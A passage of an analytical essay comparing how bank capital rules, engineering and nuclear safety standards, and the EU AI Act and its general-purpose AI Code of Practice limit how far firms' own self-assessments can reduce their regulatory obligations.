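These results cover only one type of lending, and government support during the pandemic probably kept some weak companies from defaulting. But EBA (2026) found a similar pattern over a longer period. For every class of lending it examined, banks' average estimates of default probability were higher than average default rates over ten years.

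The EBA also compared these regulatory figures with the estimates banks make for their published accounts. The regulatory figures were usually higher, the opposite of what we would expect if banks lowered only those figures. For loans to companies, the accounting estimate of default risk was typically about 80% of the regulatory one, though in about a quarter of cases it was higher. This is weak evidence of honesty, because regulatory estimates include safety margins and minimum values, and a bank that wants to report higher profits has a reason to keep its accounting estimates low.

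Supervisors' own judgements are less reassuring. When banks' figures differed from the benchmarks, supervisors considered around 10–13% of estimates unjustifiably low in several types of lending, and rarely more than 5% unjustifiably high. Random errors should be about as common in both directions. Some of the imbalance could arise because supervisors are legally required to correct underestimates and so may look harder for them. Even so, the imbalance fits what the older studies would predict.

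### What the ECB's review achieved

From 2016 to 2021, the ECB examined internal models at the big euro-area banks in its largest supervisory project. Arnal and Lannoo report that the review produced more than 5,000 findings and added about €275 billion to risk-weighted assets. That was an increase of around 12% for the models covered, and it lowered banks' ratios of highest-quality capital by about 0.7 percentage points.

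The €275 billion increase supports both sides of the argument about review. Supervisors had already approved these models, so ordinary approval had missed a great deal, but the later review found much of it and made banks hold capital for it. Not all of the increase is evidence of bias, since the ECB was also making supervision more uniform across countries, and some banks may have lost capital savings that their national supervisor had accepted.

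The number of supervisory findings is a poor guide to how bad the models were. Management Solutions (2021), a consultancy, summarised the ECB's review as showing that banks could generally build adequate models. In one part of the review, more than 70% of investigations ended without severe findings on how banks calculated default rates. Beyer and Kund studied 267 inspections between 2014 and 2020 that led supervisors to raise a bank's risk-weighted assets until it fixed its model. The number of findings had no significant effect on the size of the increase. A few severe findings, mainly on how banks handled their data, explained most of it.

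Bad data handling sounds more like carelessness than strategy, but the two are hard to separate because a bank has less reason to correct errors that save it capital. The difference may not matter much to a supervisor, since the bank ends up with too little capital either way. The result also suggests that review works better when inspectors concentrate on a few serious weaknesses instead of collecting minor ones.

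Arnal and Lannoo's case for a floor rests partly on the variability in risk-weighted assets that remained after this work. *Senior French bank regulator calls for output floor reforms* (Alexander, December 2026) reports the opposite view from a deputy at the ACPR, France's banking supervisor, who argues that the ECB's review and the repairs to credit-risk models have already dealt with that variability.

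The 2013 and 2016 Basel studies can't settle this, because they were done before the review or just as it began. The EBA figures are more useful and support the French position for default probabilities. For loans to companies, the range containing nearly all banks' average estimates narrowed from 3.5 percentage points in 2015 to 2.5 in 2025. The middle half of banks stayed about as far apart, so most of the change came from outliers moving closer to the rest. The spread also narrowed for lending to financial institutions and for retail loans secured on property. The EU's output floor came too late to have caused most of the narrowing.

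The French argument is much weaker for the other main input, the share of a loan that the bank expects to lose if the borrower defaults. For most types of lending, the spread of these estimates has no clear trend or has narrowed only slightly. Required capital is proportional to this share, so an estimate that is 20% too low reduces capital by 20%. Some differences are legitimate, since courts in some countries recover money faster than in others. But the EBA found that the amount of collateral explained only 15% of the variation in banks' estimates for company loans.

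Banks whose borrowers defaulted more often reported higher default probabilities on average, but banks with similar default histories still reported widely different figures. The EBA plans to spend the next few years finding out why. Possible reasons include the number of years of data each bank uses and the size of its safety margins.

The corrections to banks' models are also unfinished. Banks were originally due to complete most of the changes by January 2022. In September 2025, a significant share of important models still had major changes planned or under way, and supervisors expected some portfolios to comply only during 2026. Some of these banks had already done the work and were waiting for approval, so the delay is partly due to how quickly supervisors can review models.

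The evidence for the first premise is fairly strong. Banks' estimates were lower where low estimates saved capital, especially at banks that had little of it. The second premise holds for the original approval process but only partly for the more intensive review that followed. Supervisors seem to have removed most of the average bias in default probabilities, though this took years of work on a relatively small number of banks. They have made less visible progress on loss estimates. They will also have to keep checking, because default rates on most retail lending have risen since 2022 and banks' estimates for some portfolios have risen by less.

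## Kinds of limit on self-assessment in banking and engineering

The output floor applies to a bank's final total, so it can reduce the effect of errors from any source, but only once the total falls more than 27.5% below the standardised figure. Regulators also limit self-assessment at other points: some rules restrict the numbers that go into a model, and others require protection that no risk estimate can reduce.

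### Input floors

A bank's credit model starts from estimates about each loan, mainly the probability of default (PD) and the share of the loan that the bank would lose after a default (loss given default, or LGD). An input floor sets a minimum for one of these estimates. Under Basel's 2017 standard, the PD for most borrowers other than governments cannot go below 0.05%, so a bank whose model produces 0.02% has to use 0.05%.

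Estimates this low are very hard to check. A bank with 1,000 borrowers, each with a 0.02% chance of defaulting in a year, should average one default every five years. If the true rate were 0.1%, five times as high, the bank would still have about a 37% chance of seeing no defaults in a given year.

Input floors can still leave capital very low. Basel's formula for the capital needed per euro of home loans is:

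K = LGD × [Φ((Φ⁻¹(PD) + √R × Φ⁻¹(0.999)) / √(1 − R)) − PD]

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and R, which is 0.15 for home loans, measures how strongly borrowers tend to default together. The Φ term converts the average default rate into the rate for a year so bad that it should come once in a thousand years. With the minimum PD of 0.05%, the bad-year rate is about 1.16%. Subtracting the 0.05% that the bank already expects and multiplying by the minimum LGD for home loans, 5%, gives 0.055%. The €200,000 home loan from the earlier example would therefore need about €110 of capital, compared with €3,480 under the output floor.

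Input floors also have no effect on moderate understatement. In the German example, even the understated PD of about 0.3% was far above the 0.05% minimum.

### Exclusions

Regulators can also bar banks from using their own models for a type of exposure. The Basel Committee did this in 2017 for banks' holdings of shares, which now always get standardised risk weights. For loans to other banks and to companies in groups with revenue above €500 million, a bank may still estimate the probability of default (PD) but must use the regulator's figure for loss given default (LGD), which is 40% for an ordinary unsecured loan to a large company. The Committee reasoned that some exposures, such as those that rarely default, cannot be modelled reliably.

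Partial exclusion seems well targeted, because supervisors' reviews have made the least visible progress on loss estimates. But banks can still model losses on home loans and loans to smaller companies.

An exclusion works only if the regulator knows in advance which estimates will be unreliable. It also discards good estimates along with bad ones, including those that would have shown more risk than the standard table. And it gives firms a reason to move business into areas where they can still use a model.

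To address a similar problem, US regulators proposed in March 2026 that banks should save no capital by reclassifying assets. Different rules apply to assets a bank trades and assets it holds for longer, so moving an asset from one category to the other may lower the bank's capital requirement. Under the proposal, a bank could still reclassify the asset but would have to add the whole reduction back, according to Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026), a law firm's guide to the proposal.

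### Safety margins

A safety margin raises the firm's own estimate. In Basel's market-risk standard, a bank multiplies its main modelled loss figure by at least 1.5. The multiplier depends on how many times in 250 trading days the bank's losses exceeded the level it estimated they would exceed one day in a hundred. A sound model should produce two or three of these breaches. The multiplier is 1.5 for up to four breaches, 1.83 for seven, and 2 for ten or more. A modelled figure of €100 million would become €150 million, €183 million or €200 million.

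A margin scales with the estimate, so it corrects little when the estimate is far too low. If the modelled figure is €10 million when it should be €100 million, even the highest multiplier only raises it to €20 million. The output floor handles such errors better because its reference comes from outside the model. A firm that knows the margin in advance can also offset it by choosing slightly more favourable assumptions.

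Tying the margin to a track record helps, but a track record requires observations. A trading desk produces 250 a year, while a firm estimating the chance of a rare disaster may have none. The same difficulty applies to the safety margins in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.

### The leverage ratio

The leverage ratio does not depend on risk estimates. The Basel rules require a bank's Tier 1 capital, mostly shareholders' money and retained profits, to equal at least 3% of its total exposures, including commitments that are not on its balance sheet. A loan to a government counts the same as a loan of equal size to a struggling restaurant.

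The risk-based rules require Tier 1 capital of 6% of RWAs, or 8.5% with the standard buffer. The leverage ratio is therefore the stricter rule when:

0.03 × exposures > 0.085 × RWAs

This happens when the average risk weight is below about 35%. Take a bank with €100 billion of home loans like the one above and nothing else. Its Tier 1 requirement, including the buffer, would be:

| Basis | RWAs (€ billion) | Tier 1 capital (€ billion) |
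| --- | --- | --- |
| Internal model (12% weight) | 12 | 1.02 |
| Output floor | 21.75 | 1.85 |
| Standardised approach (30% weight) | 30 | 2.55 |
| Leverage ratio | – | 3.00 |

The leverage ratio is the strictest of the four here, so this bank's model does not affect how much Tier 1 capital it needs. The output floor protects only against errors in models, while the leverage ratio also protects against errors in the standardised weights. But the ratio treats truly safe loans as if they were no safer than average. A bank with such loans could switch to loans with an average weight of up to 35% without needing more Tier 1 capital.

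*Courting Crisis* (Kress, 2026) calls the leverage ratio blunt but harder to game than risk-based rules, and argues that the two support each other because they measure different things. Recent US changes show how that support can weaken. From 2014, the US required its eight largest banks to maintain a leverage ratio of at least 5%. A rule finalised in November 2025 lowered this to 3% plus half of each bank's surcharge for its importance to the global financial system, for an average requirement of 3.9%. According to Kress, regulators justified the cut by saying that the risk-based rules would remain the main constraint. Four months later, they proposed changes that would lower the risk-based requirements too.

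Federal Reserve staff, by contrast, write that the 2025 change reinforced the leverage ratio's role as a backstop and removed unintended incentives (Aiken, Barger and colleagues, 2026, *Basel III proposal, GSIB surcharge proposal, and standardized approach proposal*). Their concern about incentives is reasonable, because a backstop that is usually the binding rule does push banks towards riskier assets. But Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor who voted against the rule, thought the cut went much too far. He put the reduction in capital requirements for the banks inside these groups at $219 billion (Barr, 2025, *Statement on Enhanced Supplementary Leverage Ratio Final Rule*).

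### A ceiling in the US proposal of March 2026

A standard figure can also be a ceiling. If S is the modelled requirement and D the standardised one, the two rules work in opposite directions:

floor: max(S, 0.725 × D)

ceiling: min(S, D)

Suppose D is 100. When the model gives 60, the floor raises the requirement to 72.5 and the ceiling leaves it at 60. When the model gives 130, the floor has no effect and the ceiling cuts the requirement to 100.

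For market risk, the US proposal uses the standardised result as a ceiling. Barr (2026), in *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals*, objected to this and to the proposal's complete rejection of the output floor. The ceiling helps a bank only when its own model shows more risk than the standardised result. A bank has no financial reason to exaggerate its risk, so regulators should probably trust these model results most.

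Regulators have a reason to make models attractive to banks. According to a statement from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), one of the three agencies behind the proposal, the market-risk framework would encourage banks to use more risk-sensitive models. A bank may hesitate to build a model that could raise its requirement, and a ceiling removes that danger. But a bank with a ceiling and no floor benefits from every low result and can ignore the high ones.

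The rest of the proposal is much more restrictive about models. According to the Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026), it would remove the "advanced approaches", under which the largest US banks use their own models of credit and operational risk. Aiken and colleagues judged that these models added complexity and burden without enough benefit. The largest banks would instead use one set of standardised weights for credit risk and a formula for operational risk. According to a Federal Reserve (2026) statement supporting the proposal, ending the use of credit-risk models is the proposal's biggest departure from the international standard and makes US requirements higher than those for foreign banks.

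Arnal and Lannoo therefore warn against describing the proposal as simply abolishing the output floor. Such a floor has little to limit at a bank that cannot model its loans. They consider market risk the real problem, especially for banks that trade heavily.

Market-risk models would still face other checks. A bank would need approval for each trading desk. Simpson Thacher describes two tests that the desk would have to pass every quarter, one comparing predicted with actual losses and the other comparing the risk model with the model the bank uses for its accounts. A desk that failed the first test would have to switch to the standardised method immediately. A middling result on the second would reduce the capital saving from using the risk model. In Basel's version of this rule, the bank loses half the saving if all its approved desks have middling results, and less if only some do. For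 example, if the standardised figure were 100 and the modelled one 60, a bank whose approved desks all had middling results would count 80. The US proposal would suspend automatic penalties under the second test for three years.

The proposal would also change an existing US floor. The largest banks now calculate each capital ratio with and without the advanced approaches and must use the lower result. This is equivalent to setting f to 100% in the floor formula, so the advanced models cannot lower the requirement. The system dates from a 2011 rule implementing the Collins Amendment, a law that makes the general capital requirements for banks a minimum for every bank.

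Sullivan & Cromwell's *Bank Regulatory Capital* (2026) explains how the proposal appears designed to satisfy that law with a single calculation. Banks outside the largest group could choose between two methods, so the generally applicable requirement would in effect be the lower of the two results. The requirement under the largest banks' method could never fall below that. The law would still be in force, but its floor would have no effect because regulators would have redefined the requirement it is based on.

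Banks would keep one form of self-assessment in credit risk. If a bank's own rating system met certain criteria and classed a company as investment grade, the bank could give that company a risk weight of 65% instead of the current 100%. The weight could not go below 65%, however favourable the rating.

The proposal was not yet final on 1 December 2026, when Schroeder (2026) reported in *Fed set to finalize 'Basel' bank capital rules by end of year* that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, expected a vote that month. The final rule could differ from the March text.

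### Earthquakes and wind

Bank capital is an amount of money, so a regulator can easily require 72.5% of it. Structural engineers use similar ratios for physical strength. ASCE 7, the American Society of Civil Engineers' standard for the loads a building must withstand, sets one ratio for earthquakes and another for wind.

The standard method for earthquake design multiplies the building's weight by a coefficient to get the total sideways force at its base. The coefficient depends on local ground motion, the type of structure and the building's natural period, which is how long it takes to sway back and forth once. Engineers can also use a computer model that breaks the swaying into several patterns and combines their effects. This model often gives a lower total force.

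The 2010 edition of ASCE 7 required engineers to scale up the forces from a computer model if their total was below 85% of the figure from the standard formula. The 2016 edition raised this threshold to 100%, and the 2022 edition kept it there. If the formula gives 5,000 kilonewtons and the model gives 3,500, the 2010 rule produces 4,250 and the newer rule 5,000. The change came partly from collapse simulations in which buildings designed with the model tended to do worse than those designed with the formula.

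Even with a floor of 100%, the engineer still uses the model to work out how the force is distributed across the building, which the simple formula does only roughly. This is a good argument against the idea that a very high floor makes self-assessment pointless. But scaling the total does not correct a model that puts too little of the force on a weak storey, just as the output floor can fail to correct one very optimistic model inside a large bank.

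ASCE 7 also lets the engineer's model affect the reference figure, within limits. A longer natural period usually lowers this standard force, and computer models tend to give long periods because they leave out partition walls and other parts that stiffen a building. The standard therefore caps the period at between 1.4 and 1.7 times the value from a simple formula. For many mid-height and tall buildings, the force is inversely proportional to the period, so it can fall to about 71% of what the formula's period would give under a cap of 1.4, or about 59% under a cap of 1.7. Basel is stricter, since it bans the main internal models from the reference calculation. ASCE 7 has some reason to be more lenient, because its simple formula is designed to give short periods.

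Under the wind rule, engineers can test a scale model of a building in a wind tunnel, but the main design loads normally cannot go below 80% of the standard calculation. One reason is that the tunnel results may reflect shelter from neighbouring buildings that could later be demolished. The floor drops to 50% if no particular neighbour influences the result, or if the engineers also test with the influential neighbours removed.

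Suppose the standard load is 10,000 kilonewtons and the wind-tunnel test gives 6,000. The engineers must design the building for 8,000. If tests without the neighbouring buildings give 6,500, a lower floor applies and the engineers can use 6,500, because they have ruled out a specific cause of overconfidence. The output floor has no such exception, so a bank that proves its borrowers are unusually safe still faces 72.5%.

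### Safety equipment

Some safety properties do not add up the way forces do. Two unreliable sensors of the same design may not be as good as one reliable sensor, because the same fault can disable both. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems such as automatic shut-offs in chemical plants, therefore uses four safety integrity levels (SILs). For equipment that has to act only occasionally, each higher level cuts the chance of failure when needed tenfold. SIL 1 equipment fails between one time in 10 and one in 100, and SIL 3 equipment fails between one time in 1,000 and one in 10,000.

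A manufacturer calculates the failure rate, but the calculation alone does not decide which SIL it may claim. The 2010 edition also looks at the system's architecture. For complex components such as microprocessors, its main route sets these maximum levels:

| Share of failures that are safe or detected | No fault tolerated | One fault tolerated | Two faults tolerated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 60% | Not allowed | SIL 1 | SIL 2 |
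| 60% to below 90% | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 |
| 90% to below 99% | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
| 99% or more | SIL 3 | SIL 4 | SIL 4 |

A shut-off controller with a calculated failure rate of one in 2,000 falls in the range for SIL 3. But if 85% of its failures are safe or detected and it has no backup, its maker can claim only SIL 1. To claim SIL 3, the maker would have to redesign the controller to keep working after two faults or improve its fault detection, because recalculating the failure rate would not raise the limit.

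This protects against a failure-rate calculation that is wrong by a factor of 10 or even 100. But the share of safe failures is also an estimate. The 2010 edition stopped manufacturers from raising this share by counting failures of parts that had no effect on safety. It also added a second route for equipment with good reliability data from real use. Even on this route, SIL 3 systems normally have to tolerate one fault.

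A related standard for the process industries, IEC 61511, limits how far an assessment can lower the protection a plant needs. Engineers may count the plant's ordinary control system, which keeps temperature and pressure in range, as one layer of protection. Unless that system meets the requirements for safety equipment, they can credit it with reducing risk by a factor of at most 10, however well it performs in their calculations.

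Suppose a hazard requires a 2,000-fold reduction in risk, which would call for a SIL 3 shut-off. The engineers calculate that the control system already reduces the risk 1,000-fold. If the standard accepted this, only a twofold reduction would remain and the plant would need no SIL-rated shut-off. With the limit, the engineers can count only a tenfold reduction, so a 200-fold reduction remains and the plant needs a SIL 2 shut-off, one level lower than without the assessment.

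### Nuclear power

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission lets power companies use risk calculations to support changes to their plants. The 2018 version of its Regulatory Guide 1.174 treats an increase of less than one in a million per year in the chance of core damage as very small. To be approved, even a change with such a small increase must keep adequate safety margins and be consistent with defence in depth, which means having several independent layers of protection so that one failure does not cause a disaster.

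A company might want to stop maintaining a system that cools the containment building, the structure meant to hold in radioactive material after an accident. It might calculate that core damage is so unlikely that the system hardly affects total risk. The NRC would still ask whether the plant was relying too heavily on preventing accidents and too little on containing them, and whether backup systems remained independent and different enough that one cause could not disable them all.

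A separate NRC regulation, 10 CFR 50.69, lets companies apply less demanding rules to equipment that matters little for safety. It too requires the process for sorting equipment to maintain defence in depth. A May 2025 executive order directed the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale, so the details may change.

The calculation is not enough on its own because it includes only the accidents that analysts thought of. A strong containment building also helps in accidents that nobody listed, but several copies of the same protection may not. At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, for example, a single tsunami disabled nearly all the plant's backup generators.

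Defence in depth is less rigid than a list of required equipment. The NRC can accept a weaker layer if the overall balance remains reasonable, and companies can apply for exemptions from specific rules. This lets the NRC approve sensible changes, but it brings back the case-by-case judgement that a fixed limit is supposed to reduce.

### A ratio, a tier limit and a non-waivable core

A regulator could set a floor in three ways. A ratio preserves a minimum percentage of the default obligation, as the output floor and the ASCE 7 rules do. A tier limit caps the number of levels by which an assessment can lower the required protection, as IEC 61511 does when it limits the credit given for control systems. A non-waivable core is a list of obligations that no assessment can remove. Defence in depth is a loose version of such a core, and the leverage ratio and Basel's ban on banks using their own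 models for shareholdings are stricter versions.

These limits would affect a hypothetical chemical tank differently. By default, its owner must provide 1,000 hours of inspection a year, an electronic shut-off at safety integrity level (SIL) 3 and a mechanical valve that releases excess pressure. The owner concludes from a self-assessment that dangerous pressure is so unlikely that the tank needs none of these. A ratio of 70% would still require 700 hours of inspection a year. A tier limit of one level would still require a shut-off at SIL 2. If the core included the valve, the owner would still have to provide it.

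The tier limit works well if the owner has underestimated how often dangerous pressure builds up. Even at the lower level, the shut-off will stop at least 99 in 100 cases, whether the estimate was wrong by a factor of 10 or 1,000. The ratio also limits the reduction however large the mistake, but 700 hours of inspection may not provide 70% of the safety of 1,000. If the owner skips the 300 most useful hours, the tank could lose most of the benefit.

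Suppose instead that the assessment left out power surges, and a surge disables the electronics just as pressure rises. More inspection would probably not help, and neither would a better shut-off if the surge disables that too, but the mechanical valve would still work. A core protects best of the three against causes of harm that the assessment missed, provided that the items on the list do not all depend on the same thing.

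Each form also has its own weakness. A ratio needs a measurable quantity and a sound reference figure. A tier limit allows every assessment to be wrong by one level, which at a chemical plant can mean a tenfold higher chance that the shut-off fails. A firm that chooses its own starting level can also get round the limit by starting low. A core does not protect obligations that are not on the list, and a firm can meet the listed ones badly, for example by fitting a valve that is too small.

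None of the three would help if the default were wrong. If the real danger were corrosion under the tank and the inspection rules covered only the top, the owner would still have to spend 700 hours inspecting the top. A regulator could let firms replace a required safeguard with a different one of equal strength, but someone would then have to judge whether the two were equal.

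## How EU AI rules limit self-assessed relief

EU law lets AI developers reduce their obligations through their own assessments in two main ways. Article 6 of the AI Act lets a company conclude that a system for a sensitive use, such as hiring, is not high-risk. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary code linked to the Act, lets developers of the most capable models skip some duties when a new model is no more dangerous than an accepted older one. Under both, some duties apply whatever the developer concludes.

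### The Article 6 exemption

The AI Act lists uses of AI in eight areas, including education, employment, law enforcement and migration, and presumes that systems for those uses are high-risk. By default, the company that puts such a system on the market (the provider) must manage its risks, use training data of adequate quality, write technical documentation and make human oversight possible, among other duties. Organisations that use the system also have duties.

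The provider may treat a listed system as exempt if it meets any one of four conditions. The European Commission's *Article 6*, a page in its online guide to the Act, gives the legal text. In plainer words, the system must be intended to do one of the following:

1. perform a narrow procedural task
2. improve the result of something a person has already finished
3. detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
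4. prepare for an assessment that someone else will make.

According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the exemption requires no separate risk assessment beyond its four conditions, so a provider using it does not have to estimate how likely the system is to cause harm. The Commission wants providers to read the conditions narrowly and to keep in mind that an exempt system should not materially influence the outcome of a decision.

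The self-assessment under Article 6 depends on what kind of job the system does, which an outsider with access to the system can often check in an afternoon. A bank's risk estimate, by contrast, can be slightly too low for years before defaults reveal the error.

But the relief is all or nothing. If the system qualifies, the high-risk duties no longer apply to the provider or the organisations that use it. In the floor formula, f is zero and S can only be 0 or D. The provider must still write down its assessment before release, register the system in an EU database and give authorities the assessment on request. The assessment should explain the system's purpose, why it falls under a listed use, which condition it meets and why it does not profile people. These duties form a non-waivable core, but they are all paperwork. They help others find a wrong classification but don't directly make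 the system safer.

Total relief is reasonable for many of the systems that qualify. If a tool only finds times for job interviews, a floor at 50% of the high-risk duties would make its provider do a lot of work for almost no benefit. But near the boundary, a small change in a provider's self-assessment can remove all the high-risk duties, whereas a bank that slightly lowers its risk estimate saves only a little capital. In one of the Commission's examples, a tool that writes job descriptions from a recruiter's list of qualifications is exempt, but a tool that chooses the qualifications itself is high-risk. If the high-risk duties cost €200,000 and the exemption paperwork €5,000 (invented figures), the provider of the second tool could save €195,000 by describing it as the first kind. The German banks gave lower risk estimates where these saved them capital, so providers would probably show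 some bias when classifying borderline systems.

Under the Act, a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the four conditions for exemption. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. This rule resembles Basel's ban on internal models for shareholdings. However, the provider is the first to judge whether its system profiles anyone. The exemption also does not cover systems that are high-risk under a separate rule on products such as medical devices.

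### A tool that sorts job applications

The Act's list includes systems that analyse and filter job applications. Suppose a company sells a tool that reads CVs and is deciding which features to offer. The Commission's draft examples give these results:

| What the tool does | Result | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Organises information from CVs in a database that recruiters can search | Exempt | Limited function with no material effect on selection |
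| Checks applicants' professional licences against official registers | Exempt | Narrow procedural task |
| Scores applicants or lists the top five | High-risk | Evaluates candidates and shapes the shortlist |
| Looks for bias in past hiring decisions, using anonymised data | Exempt | Detects patterns in completed decisions |
| Looks for unusual hiring decisions and evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics | High-risk | Profiles the recruiters |

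The company could not make the scoring tool exempt by requiring a recruiter to take the final decision. The scores would still be a main input to that decision, and the European Commission rules out exempting a system simply by adding human involvement. Splitting the product into one module that organises the CVs and another that scores them would not work either, because the Commission treats the two as a single system when their joint output materially influences decisions about individuals. A truly separate module, such as one for scheduling interviews, can remain exempt.

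The searchable database is a harder case than the table suggests. Suppose a recruiter searches for "nurse with intensive-care experience" and gets 400 CVs. A tool that lists them alphabetically is organising information, but if it puts the best matches first, the recruiter may never look beyond the first 30, and the ranking then works as a shortlist. The Act's recitals (the explanatory notes before the legal text) give searching as an example of a preparatory task, but the Commission counts prioritising some applications over others as evaluation. The Commission's reading seems better, since a recruiter who sees only the top of the list is relying on the tool's assessment of the candidates. A provider could still sincerely conclude that the tool is preparatory, and that conclusion stands until an authority reviews it.

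Even the Commission confuses two of the conditions in its draft, which describes the CV database as a narrow procedural task but cites the condition for preparatory tasks. The mistake does not affect the result, because meeting one condition is enough.

### Checks after the fact

A provider can use the Article 6 exemption without anyone's approval, unlike a bank that wants to use its own model. National authorities can later examine the system, order the provider to meet the high-risk requirements, and fine it if it misclassified the system to avoid them.

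How well fines deter misclassification depends on how often authorities examine exempted systems. If the exemption saves €195,000 and authorities examine one in 50 exempted systems at random, a provider that cared only about money would misclassify its system unless it expected a fine of nearly €10 million if caught. Authorities could catch more misclassified systems by choosing suspicious cases instead, but they need information about exempted systems to do that.

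In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, reduced that information. It kept the duty to register exempted systems but removed two items from the entry, including a short summary of why the provider considers the system exempt. The register still shows which condition the provider relies on, so a journalist or competitor looking up the CV database might see that the provider claims it performs a preparatory task, but not the argument for that claim. Authorities can still request the full assessment, but they first need a reason to ask.

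Lawmakers wanted registration to be simpler and more proportionate. Dropping the summary seems to save providers little work, since they have to write the full assessment anyway and could copy a few sentences from it. The summary was probably the most useful part of the entry for outsiders.

The Omnibus also postponed the classification rules and the main duties for listed systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. A system already on the market by then comes under the high-risk rules only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A company that launches its CV-scoring tool in 2027 may therefore not need an exemption for years. Because of the delay, evidence on how providers use the exemption will not exist until 2028 at the earliest.

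The Commission's guidance is also late. The Act required it by 2 February 2026, but the draft came out on 19 May. According to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026), consultation ran until 23 July and the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year. The final version will not be binding. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, so a provider could argue in court for a more generous reading of the conditions.

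### A limit on changing the exemption

Article 6 also restricts how the Commission can change the four conditions, which it can do without a new law. It may add or modify conditions if there is concrete and reliable evidence that some listed systems pose no significant risk. It must delete a condition if the same standard of evidence shows that this is necessary to maintain protection. Under Article 6(8), no change may reduce the overall level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights.

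Article 6(8) sets a floor under the rule itself, meant to prevent the Commission from gradually weakening the AI Act. Such a floor could be useful because a similar weakening happened in banking, where the EU's temporary lower risk weights for unrated companies reduced the output floor even though the 72.5% figure stayed the same. But there is no measure of the AI Act's overall level of protection, so the Commission could tighten one condition slightly and argue that this makes up for loosening another.

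Article 6(8) also does not bind the European Parliament and the Council, which can amend the Act however they like. In 2026 they postponed the high-risk rules by 16 months but left paragraphs 3 to 8 of Article 6 unchanged.

The duty to delete a bad condition may be hard to trigger because it requires evidence of harm from exempted systems, which providers test and document least. The shorter register entries make that evidence harder to collect.

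### Four risks that every signatory must assess

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk, which are roughly the most capable models on the market. Their providers must assess and reduce risks that could spread widely through society. The Code of Practice describes one way to meet these duties. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, July 2025) is the part on the most serious risks.

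Companies choose whether to sign the Code. *GPAI Signatory Taskforce*, a newsletter item from early 2026, counted 29 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta did not sign. Meta must still comply with the Act but can propose its own way to do so. The Code's fixed lists are therefore non-waivable only for companies that have agreed to them.

Every signatory must assess four risks for each model the chapter covers:

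- helping people to carry out chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, or causing such accidents
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

A developer can't skip any of these systemic risks, even if it considers its model harmless in that respect. It has to test the model, work out how the harm could come about, and estimate how likely and how severe it would be. It must also look for other systemic risks, but it uses its own judgement to decide which of those to add to the list.

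For the four risks, the developer must also define measurable tiers based mainly on what the model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. For other risks, it may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. The Code also calls for state-of-the-art methods in many cases, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk.

This core is much more demanding than the one in Article 6, where a provider that qualifies for the exemption need not test anything. But it covers only the assessment. The developer writes the risk tiers, chooses the safeguards for each one and defines how much risk is acceptable, usually in the kind of safety framework that several companies had already adopted voluntarily. The Code gives examples of safeguards, including filtering training data, training the model to refuse dangerous requests and limiting early access to vetted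 users.

Two signatories with identical models could therefore owe different safeguards. A regulator could not impose a floor of 72.5% here, because there is no standard amount to apply the percentage to. The developer may not release a model whose risks it finds unacceptable, but it can satisfy that rule with very little protection if it defines "acceptable" leniently. The main check is the report that the developer must send to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

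### Models similar to a safe one

The Code's broadest relief is for "similarly safe or safer" models. A developer compares its new model with a safe reference model, usually one of its own. The reference model must either have passed the full assessment or have been on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025. The developer must also know the reference model well and have no reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

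The new model has to pass three tests, separately for each risk:

1. The developer foresees no materially different way in which the model could cause the harm.
2. On relevant light-weight benchmarks (quick standard tests), the model scores no higher than the reference. The developer may disregard minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.
3. There are no known differences, for example in design or safeguards, that could materially raise the risk.

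A model that passes escapes these duties:

| Duty lifted | Scope of the relief |
| --- | --- |
| Evaluation by independent outside experts as part of the full assessment | Each risk for which the model qualifies |
| Free access for outside evaluators after release, including to a version with the fewest safeguards | Each risk for which the model qualifies |
| An updated report to the AI Office every six months, for a developer's most capable models | Only if the model qualifies for every risk the developer identified |
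| A published summary of the model report | If the model qualifies |

The developer must still do its own assessment, maintain its safeguards, submit its first report to the AI Office and report serious incidents, so the relief mostly removes outside scrutiny. Giving that up on the basis of a self-assessment is odd, but there is a decent argument that qualified evaluators are scarce and should spend their time on a new, more capable model rather than another minor update of an old one. In the talk *The EU Code of Practice*, Siméon Campos of the nonprofit SaferAI describes the clause as broad and says it helps keep the Code focused on the frontier.

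The risk-by-risk design is stricter than the output floor, which a bank applies to its total, because good results on one risk can't offset worse results on another. For example, a model that is no better than its predecessor at biology but much better at hacking still needs outside evaluation for cyberattacks.

Treating every model from before July 2025 as a possible reference poses limited danger, even though some of them never went through the Code's process. A developer can use an old model as the reference for a new one only if the new one is about as weak, and the public has had well over a year to discover what the old models can do.

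The allowance for minor increases is a more serious weakness. A developer could release ten models, each scoring one point higher than the last on a test of dangerous capabilities, and use each as the reference for the next. The tenth would then score nine points above the first, which may be the only one that outsiders tested. The Code does not clearly rule this out. A reference model must have completed "the full systemic risk assessment and mitigation process", and it is debatable whether a model that skipped outside evaluation has done so. The AI Office could prevent this by requiring developers to compare every model with the last one that outside experts evaluated.

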